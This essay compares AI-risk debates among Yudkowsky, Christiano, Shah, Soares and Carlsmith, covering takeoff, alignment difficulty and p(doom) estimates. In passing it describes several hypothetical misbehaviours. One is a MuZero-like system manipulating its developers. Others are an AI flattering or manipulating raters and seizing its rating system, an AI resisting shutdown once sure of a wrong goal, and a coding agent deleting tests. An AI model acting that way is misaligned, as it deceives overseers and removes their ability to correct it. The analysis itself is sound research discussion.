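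There are good reasons not to take these figures at face value. Yudkowsky got his by doubling someone else's, and Christiano changed his several times within days. If Christiano had stayed at 4%, the ratio would have been 4 to 1. One reader suggested that a ratio of about 1.05 to 1 would be more sensible, since neither man had put much work into the question, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much. Both thought gold was unlikely. Another reader guessed that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%.

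The result is even weaker evidence about takeoff. Christiano noted beforehand that theorem proving had attracted little investment and had no real trend to extrapolate, and his view allows for jumps in fields like that. The bet also didn't test whether world output will double in four years, since an AI could win gold whether the world goes on to have such a doubling or ends abruptly.

Even so, Christiano had said that a gold medal might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depends more on how hard engineers try than on the steady growth of models. That is a large change to base on one result, and he sounded tentative about it.

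In the comments, Christiano also offered a bet much closer to the real dispute. He gave a 25% chance that automation would make the world economy grow by more than 10% a year for four years running before 2045. Four years of 10% growth would add about 46% to world output, well short of doubling it. He recognised that Yudkowsky could hardly win this bet before 2045 unless the world was ending.

### Which picture have events favoured?

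By the time the Olympiad results arrived, one reader of Christiano's post had lost track of what the two men's models were. Another recalled that people often confused AI arriving late with takeoff being gradual, because Christiano had seemed to believe both. When AI arrives and how gradual takeoff is are separate questions, and the evidence since 2021 bears on them differently.

Christiano seems to have underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. In September 2021 he predicted that the computing power needed for a given AI task would usually fall by less than half each year. In his 2026 review of Cotra's forecast, Alexander cited figures that put algorithms at about three times as efficient each year, which would cut the computing power needed by about two thirds. The measures may not match exactly, but the gap is large.

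Christiano has done better on continuity. He expected developers to reach human-level AI mainly by making existing systems larger, perhaps with a different training objective. Yudkowsky expected them to need a big change in design first, and Alexander saw no sign of one. Investment has also grown as Christiano predicted. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. That budget is for infrastructure rather than one AI system, but Yudkowsky had said that observers should start to lean slightly towards Christiano once a project passed $50 billion.

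Christiano now thinks that AI might fully automate AI research within months to years, and that an intelligence explosion might follow. This brings him closer to Yudkowsky on dates but not clearly on takeoff, because he already believed in 2021 that the doublings would come faster and faster once AI took over the research.

World output hasn't doubled in four years or in one, so Christiano's test is still unresolved. A four-year doubling would prove him right, but ordinary growth is consistent with both views, and Yudkowsky's could be confirmed only once takeoff happens. Yudkowsky wrote that even if AI did double the economy over four years, everyone would still die. Christiano was less pessimistic, but he also said that the basic danger from misaligned AI has almost nothing to do with the speed of takeoff.

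## How does the difference play out over the difficulty of alignment?

Whatever the speed of takeoff, the outcome depends on whether developers can make powerful AI pursue what they intend. Shah and Yudkowsky argued about this in chats from 6 to 14 November 2021. Shah accepted that an AI able to reason its way to high-impact plans would be dangerous if it had a bad goal, but he wanted to know why Yudkowsky was so sure the goal would be bad.

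### A theory about optimists

In MIRI's log of the conversation, Yudkowsky begins by arguing that people stay hopeful about AGI by describing it so loosely that its properties can change from one question to the next.

He gave the example of an AGI that "just helps humans". Asked how powerful it is, the optimist imagines it handing over recipes for protein factories that build microscopic machines, and says it could change the fate of the world. Asked how safe it is, she imagines it giving a mathematician a hint about a theorem, and says it is perfectly safe. She has never pictured a single system that is both that powerful and that safe. If she wrote out the recipe, she would see megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms, which no human could check.

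Yudkowsky asked for concrete examples of how a safe, narrow AI could help with alignment research. He expected people to find that every example was either too weak to matter or too dangerous, and then to go back to talking abstractly.

Shah gave three examples:

- An AI assistant inspects another neural network, experiments on it, and labels its parts with phrases or pictures that people understand. Researchers can then work out how the network does what it does.
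- An assistant goes further and rewrites the network as readable computer code.
- An assistant searches for inputs that make the network do something people would rate as bad. Researchers can train the network on those inputs, or use them to test whether their other safety methods worked.

He thought an AI could do all this by knowing a lot about how neural networks represent human concepts, without being generally intelligent. He also mentioned help with literature reviews. Yudkowsky replied that if literature reviews could save the world, people should already be spending $50 million on them, and Shah agreed that they weren't the main thing.

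Yudkowsky took the other ideas more seriously. He had thought of similar ones and guessed that about 5% of them work, so testing sixty might produce three that work. But he expected that better tools for looking inside AI systems would give researchers stronger evidence that the systems planned to kill them, but no way to change the plan. Shah pointed out that his third example does change the system, because researchers train it on the bad inputs.

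Yudkowsky then separated three things people might mean by AI helping with alignment. An AI brilliant enough to write the textbook that solves the problem would be deadly, he said, while an AI that reviews literature would be safe but make no difference. The third was researchers using AI to read and adjust existing networks, which he said had always been the plan and wouldn't be enough. Shah said he meant the third. He agreed that the distinction was useful, but found it revealing that this had turned out not to be their point of disagreement.

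Shah remained optimistic after making his view concrete, so Yudkowsky's theory doesn't fit him well. Yudkowsky later acknowledged that Shah had already been more concrete than Christiano ever was with him. One conversation can't show how many other optimists the theory fits.

### What the story of doom leaves out

Shah had the same complaint about pessimists. He could easily picture a misaligned superintelligence designing a pathogen, but he said the story was vague about how developers had built it and why it was misaligned enough to cause extinction. He found simple concrete stories about the future wrong and complicated ones implausible, whether they ended well or badly.

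Yudkowsky offered a story based on MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play games without being told the rules. He imagined a much larger system like it:

1. Developers train it on video games, puzzles, simple robot tasks, and predicting text and images.
2. The games improve its planning, and the text gives it an understanding of the humans who produced it.
3. It realises that humans affect some of its tasks and starts making plans to influence them. Yudkowsky compared this to learning to deal with Goombas, the small enemies that get in the player's way in *Super Mario Bros*.
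4. The developers notice the manipulation and recognise the warning. They can suppress the behaviour but can't fix its cause, and meanwhile other groups come closer to building the same thing.

In Yudkowsky's expected scenario, this happens at DeepMind, and he was willing to suppose that the company's head understood the danger. Shah accepted most of the story, though he wasn't sure it would happen so quickly. A week later, Shah pointed out that Yudkowsky still hadn't said which wrong goal the system was pursuing or how training had produced it.

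Yudkowsky answered that this would be very hard to guess, just as it would have been hard to predict what humans would want from knowing only that evolution favours organisms that pass on their genes. He offered to make up "weird false specifics", but Shah said these probably wouldn't change his mind. Shah was willing to accept that nobody could tell a good concrete story about this step, and that people might be in danger anyway.

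I think Shah's concession was fair, but it weakens the case against optimists. If pessimists don't have to say which wrong goal an AI would learn, because nobody can predict what training produces, then optimists aren't wrong merely because they don't say which right goal it would learn.

### Safe practice and dangerous use

The two men came closest to the real disagreement when they discussed training an AI on harmless tasks and then using it for dangerous ones. In Shah's example, an AI learns to answer tweets and emails from users' ratings while it is too weak to do serious damage or fool those users. Later, developers give a much more capable version a task like designing microscopic machines. The question is whether its goals will still match the developers' goals.

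Shah saw no strong reason to expect either success or failure, while Yudkowsky was confident of failure. Shah said it wouldn't hugely shock him if the AI had picked up the right idea from the harmless tasks alone.

Yudkowsky's reason was that he expected the AI's ability to plan to carry over to the dangerous, unfamiliar tasks, but not its corrigibility. Corrigibility is his term for whatever would keep an AI from resisting correction after its developers had built it slightly wrong. Shah had pointed out that training a robot to drive only blue cars doesn't guarantee that it will drive red ones badly, and Yudkowsky agreed that skills can carry over to new situations. Humans, for example, evolved on the savannah and can work in space.

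Soares explained why an AI might learn to plan well without learning human values. Almost every task rewards good planning, so training constantly reinforces it, but few tasks depend on the particular things humans value. Shah replied that text from the internet contains a lot about human values, and that training on human feedback is quite closely tied to those values.

Shah also questioned whether a system has to be corrigible from the start. His example was an AI that is uncertain what people want and treats their behaviour as evidence, so it would ask questions and avoid irreversible actions while it was unsure. Yudkowsky replied that whether this works depends entirely on the rule the AI uses to interpret the evidence. Nobody would need to correct an AI that had the right rule, but one with a wrong rule would become confident of the wrong goal and stop letting people shut it down. Shah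 agreed that he did not have the right rule to offer, and said he was only showing that a powerful planner can also learn what is good.

The log ends with Yudkowsky's fuller answer about where the bad goal would come from. He repeated his comparison with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes, yet people build Moon rockets and don't try to have as many descendants as possible. He then argued that even perfect learning from human ratings would be fatal, because people make systematic mistakes. If raters tend to prefer flattering answers, an AI that learns exactly what produces high ratings will learn to flatter. A powerful enough AI could get still higher ratings by manipulating the raters or taking over the rating system.

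This gives a specific mechanism, which Shah had been asking for. It shows that ratings are an unsafe target for an AI with unlimited power, but not that training will produce an AI that pursues ratings. Shah had said earlier that an AI that already understood human concepts might connect its goals to them well enough for the remaining errors not to matter.

Shah also proposed using debate to supervise an AI smarter than its supervisors. Two copies of the AI would defend different answers, and a human judge would reward the more convincing one. Developers would start with topics such as mathematical proofs and work up to asking how to make the world safe from dangerous AI. Yudkowsky asked what the judges would do if each copy said the other's plan was murderous. Shah replied that if the training generalised perfectly, there should be a chain of argument that humans could follow.

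Yudkowsky expected that large language models trained on text would not match a smart human's engineering reasoning before the world ended. He imagined people failing to get GPT-4's successors to reason usefully in writing. Shah thought such training would eventually produce the necessary reasoning, though perhaps not competitively.

Events since then favour Shah on this point. The systems that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad were language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language. But Yudkowsky had allowed that a small change of design might make a difference, and proving theorems is different from engineering. The result makes debate more practical to try, but it doesn't show that the debaters would be honest.

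### Rockets that want to explode

Shah found Yudkowsky's confidence the most puzzling part of his view. He could usually agree that a *guarantee* of safety would require solving each problem Yudkowsky raised, but not that people were nearly certain to die if they failed to solve any one of them.

Yudkowsky answered that when people describe the outcome they expect, it usually matches their best case, and the real outcome is often worse than their worst case. He gave the example of rocket engineers, who don't usually find that steel was stronger than they thought and the rocket came back with fewer scratches than expected. The forces on a rocket are so large that a mistake tends to cause an explosion. He concluded that a good forecaster should become pessimistic enough to be pleasantly surprised as often as unpleasantly, even if everyone else finds her strange.

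Yudkowsky is making a distributional argument, asking Shah to look at how first attempts at hard problems usually turn out and to shift his probabilities accordingly. How far Shah should shift them depends on whether alignment resembles rocketry. Soares suggested that an opponent might reply that plenty of things work out easily, and that people forget them because they stop being problems.

Shah tried to turn the argument into a bet on whether alignment researchers would become more pessimistic as they saw their ideas fail. But Yudkowsky was talking about a failure in which a superintelligence kills everyone, so no one would be left to collect the winnings.

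### Sentences from a history book

Two months earlier, Ngo and Yudkowsky had a similar argument about how governments would respond to AGI. Yudkowsky's leading guess was that they would do nothing useful in advance, as with the mortgage crisis of 2007. At first he wasn't sure he would put this above 50%, but he thought it was by far the most likely possibility at that level of detail. He then gave a probability above 50% for any single government such as the American or British one.

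Ngo suggested drawing a different lesson from the COVID-19 pandemic, that governments would restrict new technologies at colossal expense because of a small risk of great harm. Yudkowsky called this absurdly optimistic and thought Ngo was describing a massive failure in flattering terms. He pointed out that the US Food and Drug Administration had stopped hospitals from using their own working tests, and that governments had not agreed on a global ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous.

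Ngo offered this to show that the same events could support a hopeful reading, and that Yudkowsky kept choosing gloomy ones. He said it wasn't his mainline prediction. He asked what would have led anyone to forecast the unprecedented lockdowns. Yudkowsky admitted he hadn't forecast them and had expected the virus to spread to everyone.

Yudkowsky then contrasted the sentences in political history books with hopeful sentences about future politics, a contrast Vaniver later asked about. "Ministers ignored the warnings and later blamed each other" could come from a history book, while "Ministers saw the danger early and agreed on a fair treaty" sounds like something from a policy proposal.

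The test is a useful check on wishful thinking, but some true sentences fail it, such as Ngo's example that the world survived the Cold War. In the question thread for the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, he added that most countries still don't have nuclear energy, which a history book in Yudkowsky's style would also leave out. Yudkowsky had chosen the Cold War as the best case of cooperation he knew. The superpowers set up a direct line between their leaders and avoided steps that might lead to a full nuclear exchange. He treated that level of cooperation as an upper limit and doubted that today's governments could match it.

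So they agreed that governments sometimes avoid disaster, but disagreed about how often. The wording of a claim can't settle that, because it doesn't show how often governments have succeeded or which past cases resemble AGI.

Yudkowsky's political arguments still had some effect on Ngo, who said that the debate had moved him about 15% of the way towards Yudkowsky's position, mostly because of how hard it would be to coordinate on alignment. Soares stayed pessimistic even after politicians began to pay attention. In *How much to update on recent AI governance moves?*, he doubts that a political shake-up will fix something that is so far from working now.

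### One person's miracle

Yudkowsky used "miracle" to mean a welcome surprise that his model didn't predict. Ngo had understood it to mean an event with a negligible chance of happening, which Yudkowsky said would be no use in plans. Yudkowsky put the chance of being saved by a miracle below 10%, in large part because he believed people wouldn't be ready to take advantage of one.

Ngo became much less sure how far he and Yudkowsky disagreed, but Yudkowsky saw a difference. Ngo thought that powerful AI might not need to be the relentless planner Yudkowsky feared. Yudkowsky told him that this would count as a miracle only on Yudkowsky's own view. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* begins with the observation that AI systems had solved several grand challenges with far less general ability than people expected them to need. Someone impressed by that record can reasonably give some probability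 to useful AI that isn't very dangerous. Shah likewise said that he often saw ways to survive that involved luck but weren't as unlikely as the word "miracle" implied.

The difference affects which research seems worth doing. In this example, with invented numbers, two researchers agree about what two projects would achieve. Better methods for supervising AI would raise the chance of survival by 5 percentage points, but only if partial safety measures can be enough. Preparing for an unexpected breakthrough would raise it by 1 point, but only if partial measures can't be enough.

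| Chance that partial measures can be enough | Gain from better supervision | Gain from preparing for a surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.5 points | 0.7 points |
| 1% | 0.05 points | 0.99 points |

The first researcher should work on supervision and the second should prepare for a surprise. Both follow the same rule, and neither can persuade the other to switch without changing that first number.

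Shah hoped that debate, tools for looking inside AI, and deliberate attempts to make systems misbehave could solve many of the problems with supervision. Yudkowsky said he could produce a great many such ideas, but he mostly didn't write them up because he thought they would distract people from the kind of miracle they needed.

### Comfortable improbabilities

Yudkowsky took this further in *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*, an essay he posted on April Fools' Day 2022. Despite the date, the advice was consistent with what he had been saying for months. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment and that people should try to help it die with more dignity, which he measured by humanity's log odds of survival.

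The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction, and each doubling of the odds counts as one unit of dignity.

| Change in the chance of survival | Gain in expected survival | Gain in dignity |
|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 2% | 1 point | About 1 unit |
| From 50% to 51% | 1 point | About 0.06 units |
| From 50% to 67% | 17 points | About 1 unit |

On this scale, someone who thinks survival is very unlikely can still see her work as a substantial achievement. The scale is poor for choosing between projects in different situations, because it gives the first and last rows almost the same value.

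Yudkowsky also warns in the essay against basing plans on unlikely but comforting assumptions. He considers someone with a clever scheme that will almost certainly fail, who decides to act as if it will work because everyone will die anyway if it can't. He objects that she would be planning for a world she doesn't live in. The problem gets worse with each such assumption. If a plan relies on three independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, the chance that all three hold is only 0.8%.

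This is consistent with Yudkowsky's advice to prepare for a miracle, which meant staying ready for surprises without deciding in advance which one would come. He had told Ngo that expecting a particular breakthrough with particular benefits was like hoping to win the lottery because the first ball matched.

Yudkowsky's warning about comfortable improbabilities is good advice for anyone who privately thinks her plan is hopeless. It doesn't show that Shah was making this mistake, because he thought his hopeful cases had a meaningful probability. Yudkowsky has to show that those cases are improbable before the warning applies to them.

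### Christiano's reply

Yudkowsky published a long list of his reasons that June in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. Christiano replied later that month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that AI systems could well take power from humanity permanently, that there might be no clear warning beforehand, and that the world might respond badly even if people recognised the danger.

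Christiano thought Yudkowsky often conflated the claim that developers have to align the first critically dangerous system on the first try with the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. He accepted the first claim and rejected the second. He expected researchers to learn a lot from weaker systems, much as they do in other fields.

Shah had suggested in November that this might be the main disagreement. Yudkowsky had replied that early failures do teach people something. The researchers who hoped to make great progress on AI during one summer in the 1950s learned that the problem was harder than they had thought, but they didn't learn how to build AGI the following year. So he thought experiments had some use, but he expected them to reveal the difficulty much sooner than the solution.

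Christiano also thought that people could check alignment research done by AI, because in almost every field recognising a good solution is much easier than finding one. This directly answers Yudkowsky's claim that AI help must be either too weak to be useful or too dangerous. The argument is strongest for research whose results people can test safely, and weaker for the case Yudkowsky worries about, in which a proposal looks right on every weak system and fails on the first strong one.

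He shared Shah's complaint about concreteness, saying that Yudkowsky's stories of doom didn't seem to him to give a coherent picture of how AI would develop. He thought people mostly didn't know how hard alignment was, because society had put so little effort into it. He thought it might be very hard, and that people might fail even if it was easy.

### Have newer systems changed their minds?

By 2025 researchers could study far more capable AI, but Shah and Yudkowsky were still making much the same arguments. Shah was the lead author of Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published that April. It proposes using AI to help people supervise AI, and training that makes good behaviour more robust. In case that fails, it also proposes monitoring and limits on access, so that a misaligned system would do less harm. Shah had suggested less developed versions of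 these ideas to Yudkowsky in 2021.

Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in September of the same year. Its chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" again uses evolution to argue that training gives AI systems goals their developers didn't choose.

It is hard to decide between these views from misbehaviour in current systems, because both Yudkowsky and Shah would have expected it. When a coding agent deletes the tests it was supposed to pass, Yudkowsky can point out that training has produced something other than what the developers wanted. Shah can reply that the developers found the problem while the system was too weak to do much harm, and can now work on it.

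Shah and Yudkowsky differ more clearly about whether repairs will last. Shah's hope becomes more plausible if methods that work on one generation of AI keep working on much more capable ones, while Yudkowsky's pessimism becomes more plausible if developers repeatedly find that a repair has only hidden the problem, as in his MuZero story. Even a long run of successful repairs wouldn't fully answer Yudkowsky, because he expects the decisive failure to come in the first system too powerful for anyone to correct.

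## How does the difference play out over the probability of doom?

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) of Open Philanthropy divided the case for catastrophe into six premises, gave each a probability, and multiplied them to get about 5%. Soares put his own numbers on a shorter version of the same argument and got 77%. They disagreed about AI and about whether multiplying the probabilities of a list of steps is a fair way to estimate anything.

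### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith asks about what he calls APS systems, which are AI systems with three properties. They are advanced, meaning they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They plan, choosing actions by predicting the results. They are also strategically aware, so they understand what they could gain from having power over people. He worries that a system with the wrong goal has a reason to take power, because power helps with almost any goal.

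| By 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can build APS systems at a cost they can afford | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
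| 5. This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He defines an existential catastrophe as, roughly, an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could realistically be. The 5% is only part of his p(doom), because it excludes disasters after 2070 and disasters in which people use obedient AI to do harm.

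Carlsmith called the estimate "highly-unstable" and said he wanted to make disagreement easier rather than defend a number. The whole picture felt to him like one very specific way things could go, and he thought such visions usually turn out wrong. Most of the people he discussed it with were also already worried about AI, which could have biased him. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he left the six original figures in place, so readers can't tell which ones he had changed his mind about.

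### How much the answer moves

Small changes to the premises' probabilities make a large difference to their product. The table shows the product when someone gives all six premises the same probability.

| Probability of each premise | Product of six |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 70% | 12% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 95% | 74% |
| 99% | 94% |

Someone who is 90% sure of every premise should therefore think the conclusion is only slightly more likely than not. To be 90% sure of the conclusion, she would need to be about 98% sure of each premise.

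Carlsmith's answer would have been 12% if he had raised each of his first five figures by ten percentage points, and 1.8% if he had lowered each by ten. Using the lowest and highest figures he found reasonable, he got answers from about 1% to about 40%. He said that even his central estimate ranged from 1% to 10% depending on his mood.

A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post announcing the work, pointed out that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, and called this "an awful lot of confidence". But 35 of those 95 percentage points come from the possibility that nobody will be able to build APS systems by 2070, so the estimate is less extreme than it sounds. If developers can build them by then, Carlsmith's numbers imply a risk of about 8%.

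### Where Soares disagreed

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, called the analysis clear and well reasoned and agreed that the risk was at least 5%, but thought 5% was far too low. He first assigned probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95% to the premises of a three-premise version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix, which gave 77%. He then estimated all six premises off the cuff.

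| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Soares's figure divided by Carlsmith's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are possible | 65% | 85% | 1.31 |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 100% | 1.25 |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 90% | 2.25 |
| 4. A trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 95% | 1.46 |
| 5. Complete loss of human power | 40% | 95% | 2.38 |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 1.05 |
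| Product | 5% | 69% | 13.4 |

Premises 3 and 5 account for most of the gap. If Soares had used Carlsmith's 40% for both, his total would have been 13%. Soares and Carlsmith also differ on when they expect AI to arrive, but this matters much less, since Soares still puts the risk at 81% if APS systems are possible.

On premise 3, Soares said that hoping alignment would be easy sounded to him like hoping his code would have no bugs. He thought alignment didn't have to be extraordinarily hard, only too hard to finish between the time one team builds a sufficiently capable system and the time somebody deploys one. Carlsmith gave some probability to AI systems doing what developers train them to do, and he expected years of useful experiments on systems already similar to the dangerous ones.

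They disagreed about premise 5 because they expected different reactions to a partial disaster. Soares thought an AI capable of a trillion dollars of damage would usually be capable of killing everyone, so a smaller disaster would rarely come first. If one did, he expected people to learn nothing from it. He called COVID-19 a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics and predicted that governments still wouldn't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling but pointed to the strong public reaction against nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which were much smaller disasters. He could imagine countries threatening to bomb each other's computing centres if an AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it.

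Carlsmith explained the gap by saying that he put more weight than Soares on hopeful possibilities for many separate questions, including how easy alignment is, how fast takeoff is and how competent governments are. He gave each premise a substantial chance of being false, while Soares was often more than 90% sure that it was true. Because there are six premises, small doubts about each one combine to make a large difference in the final probability.

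### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares also suspected that Carlsmith's method had pushed the estimate down. A person who wants to look reasonably uncertain tends to give each step a probability near 50%. With *n* steps, the answer will then be close to 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. Six steps give about 1.6% and three give 12.5%, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them.

Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example, according to the wiki entry *Multiple stage fallacy*, is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican candidate for US president. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, and so about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages, so Silver's figures implied that Trump had at most a 25% chance of winning the nomination. Prediction markets gave him 75%,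 and he won it.

According to the entry, people who reason like this tend to make three mistakes:

- They don't change their minds enough when they imagine the earlier stages succeeding. Silver would have had to picture a world in which Trump had already won for months, and ask what that showed about Trump.
- They forget that there may be other routes. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to make the sixth, a fight at the party convention, unnecessary.
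- They avoid very high probabilities, so they can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages.

The first mistake can be very large. Suppose a forecaster thinks two hypotheses are equally likely. In one, each stage of a process has a 90% chance of succeeding, and in the other, each has a 10% chance. Before anything happens, she should give every stage a 50% chance. But if the first stage succeeds, the first hypothesis becomes much more likely, and she should give the second stage an 82% chance. After two successes, she should give the third 89%.

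| Number of stages | Answer if she uses 50% every time | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 36.5% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 26.6% |

Soares made the same point about Carlsmith's later premises. If the first few steps of a prediction come true years after it was written, the prediction was probably based on something real, and the remaining steps deserve more trust. He thought his own 69% was too low partly for this reason.

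### Is the method itself at fault?

Yudkowsky went too far when he called the approach a "doomed methodology" and recommended that nobody use it. Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps is always correct when each probability takes the earlier steps into account, and that is how the correct answers in the table above were calculated. The forecaster goes wrong only if she repeats her original 50%.

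Yudkowsky had also attacked an estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that someone frozen after death could later be revived. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman answered that he had taken the earlier steps into account and had said so in a footnote. He had listed only one route to revival because he thought the alternatives very unlikely. He admitted that it's hard to imagine surprising news and react to it fully. But he argued that two bad examples don't show that a method usually fails, and that businesses routinely use this one to estimate how many people who see an advertisement will buy the product.

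The comparison with businesses is helpful but limited. A company can measure, rather than imagine, how many visitors click on a link and how many of those go on to pay. Nobody has measured how often a trillion-dollar AI disaster turns into a complete loss of human control.

Carlsmith had anticipated the criticism, and his replies to Soares make it more precise. He said that some claims require many separate things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, you should break the prediction into parts and multiply their probabilities. The skill is in choosing parts that match how the world works. If several premises depend on one underlying fact, that fact should be a premise too. For example, Silver might have asked directly how likely it was that Trump was an unusually good campaigner.

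For AI, Carlsmith suggested three possible underlying facts: that takeoff is fast, that governments and companies are generally incompetent, or that Yudkowsky is right about most things. But he saw no obvious reason for the difficulty of alignment to depend on when AI arrives or how well governments respond. He was more willing to accept a link between premises 4 and 5, and was considering a higher probability for premise 5 because of it. Raising it from 40% to 80% would have doubled his overall estimate to about 10%.

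His shorter version gives some evidence that his estimate did not depend on the number of premises. If it had, three premises should have given a higher figure than six, but he got 5% both times. This evidence is weak because he had already settled on 5% and said he had grown used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

### What if a premise is false?

The second mistake in the wiki entry's list is overlooking other routes to catastrophe. Carlsmith agreed that a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises was false, which makes his 5% a lower bound. Developers might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. People might get alignment wrong even if it is easy. He said he would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

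He didn't think they could account for much more than that, because any story in which AI takes over includes most of his premises. AI can't take power from everyone without first becoming capable of it and doing a great deal of damage. In his reply to Soares, he doubted that the omitted scenarios made up close to half the risk. Even if they made up half, including them would only raise his estimate to about 10%. Soares's higher figure would therefore have to come from higher probabilities for the premises themselves, not from the omitted scenarios.

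### Which side needs many things to go right?

Carlsmith treats doom as conjunctive, meaning that six things must all happen. Soares disagrees, and thinks that doom is disjunctive, with many ways to fail, and that survival requires a long list of successes. In his example, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, the technical problem turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take alignment seriously and are competent at it. Someone trying to be moderate might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, for a survival chance of 22.5%. Soares said these weren't his own numbers.

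Cautiously choosing moderate probabilities gave Carlsmith a 5% chance of doom, but the same habit now gives about 78%. It doesn't make an estimate neutral, because the result depends on which outcome a person divides into steps.

In his appendix, Carlsmith had included a version of his argument that estimated the probability of a good outcome, which he put at 95%. Soares pointed out that a good outcome in this version requires only one of the premises to fail, so moderate probabilities push the estimate of survival up towards 63 in 64. Carlsmith replied that he had written it to address a different bias, where people think it is more sensible to give a low probability to any claim they are asked about.

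He also found the weak point in Soares's example, the word "need". Humanity might survive with less than twenty years to prepare, or researchers who weren't especially competent might solve an easy version of the problem. Suppose there is a 30% chance of surviving when at least one of the three conditions fails. The total chance of survival is then 22.5% + 0.3 × 77.5%, or about 46%, roughly double the 22.5% chance if all three conditions are necessary.

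Soares later wrote a much longer list of things that would have to go right, covering governments, technical research and the internal politics of AI companies. On that basis he put the chance of ruin above 90%. He accepted that the items are correlated, because a civilisation that handles one problem well will probably handle others well too. He concluded that no list of problems, however long, can reduce the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about how competent people will be. This answers the charge that he was committing the fallacy in reverse. It also shows that his estimate depends more on his judgement of human competence than on the length of his list.

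*Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* makes a related complaint. The reviewer would rather ask how humanity could reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely than how it could avoid a catastrophe, and he suspects that Carlsmith's framing leads people to give lower estimates of the risk. The two questions can have different answers, because people might get to 2070 without a disaster and still not know how to control the systems they have built.

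### Testing a list of steps

Any outcome that needs several conditions to hold can also be described as one that fails if any of them fails, so calling doom "disjunctive" is not evidence for it. A reader has to check whether each item on the list is meant to be enough to cause doom or only one of the conditions doom requires.

Carlsmith's six premises are together enough for a catastrophe, so their product is a minimum for the risk. Soares's three conditions are each supposed to be necessary for survival, so if he is right about that, their product is a maximum for the chance of survival. Someone could accept both sets of numbers without contradiction, since a risk of at least 78% is also a risk of at least 5%. But she would then have to assign more than 70 percentage points of risk to catastrophes in which at least one of Carlsmith's premises is false. Few such catastrophes are plausible,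 so in practice she would have to change some of the numbers. Writing out both lists is a good test because it forces her to notice when her answers don't fit together.

A disjunctive argument works best when each route to the conclusion would be enough by itself. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) uses one for the claim that AI able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform humans. For example, software gets better with more computing power, and engineers can design a system specifically for mathematics, while the human brain did not evolve for it. A critic who rebuts one of these advantages still has to rebut the others. But the advantages only support the claim that AI will become very capable, not that its goals will be wrong, so a person can accept all of them and still agree with Carlsmith about premise 3.

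Long lists of routes to disaster can also mislead. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how slight errors in the individual probabilities build up. If there are twenty independent routes to disaster and each really has a 1% chance, the total risk is 18%. If a pessimist gives each one 5%, which still sounds modest, she gets a total of 64%.

### Giving every premise a range

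Carlsmith used a single number for each premise. The essay *Dissolving AI Risk* uses a range instead. Its author, who posted it as Froolow and also published it under the name Alex Bates, entered it in 2022 for a prize from the Future Fund, a charitable fund offering money to anyone who could change its estimates of AI risk.

Froolow took survey answers to questions much like Carlsmith's premises and combined them into a large set of synthetic forecasts. The risk was below 1% in about a third of these forecasts and above 35% in about 8% of them. He concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

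An example with invented numbers shows why the results bunch up near zero. Suppose a catastrophe needs three things to happen, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%.

| How many of the three are at 90% | Risk of catastrophe | How likely this combination is |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 72.9% | 12.5% |
| Two | 8.1% | 37.5% |
| One | 0.9% | 37.5% |
| None | 0.1% | 12.5% |

There is a 50% chance that the risk is below 1%, since one low number is enough to make the product small. But the mean risk is 12.5%, and nearly three quarters of it comes from the top row. Someone could therefore use this table to say either that the risk is probably tiny or that it is one in eight.

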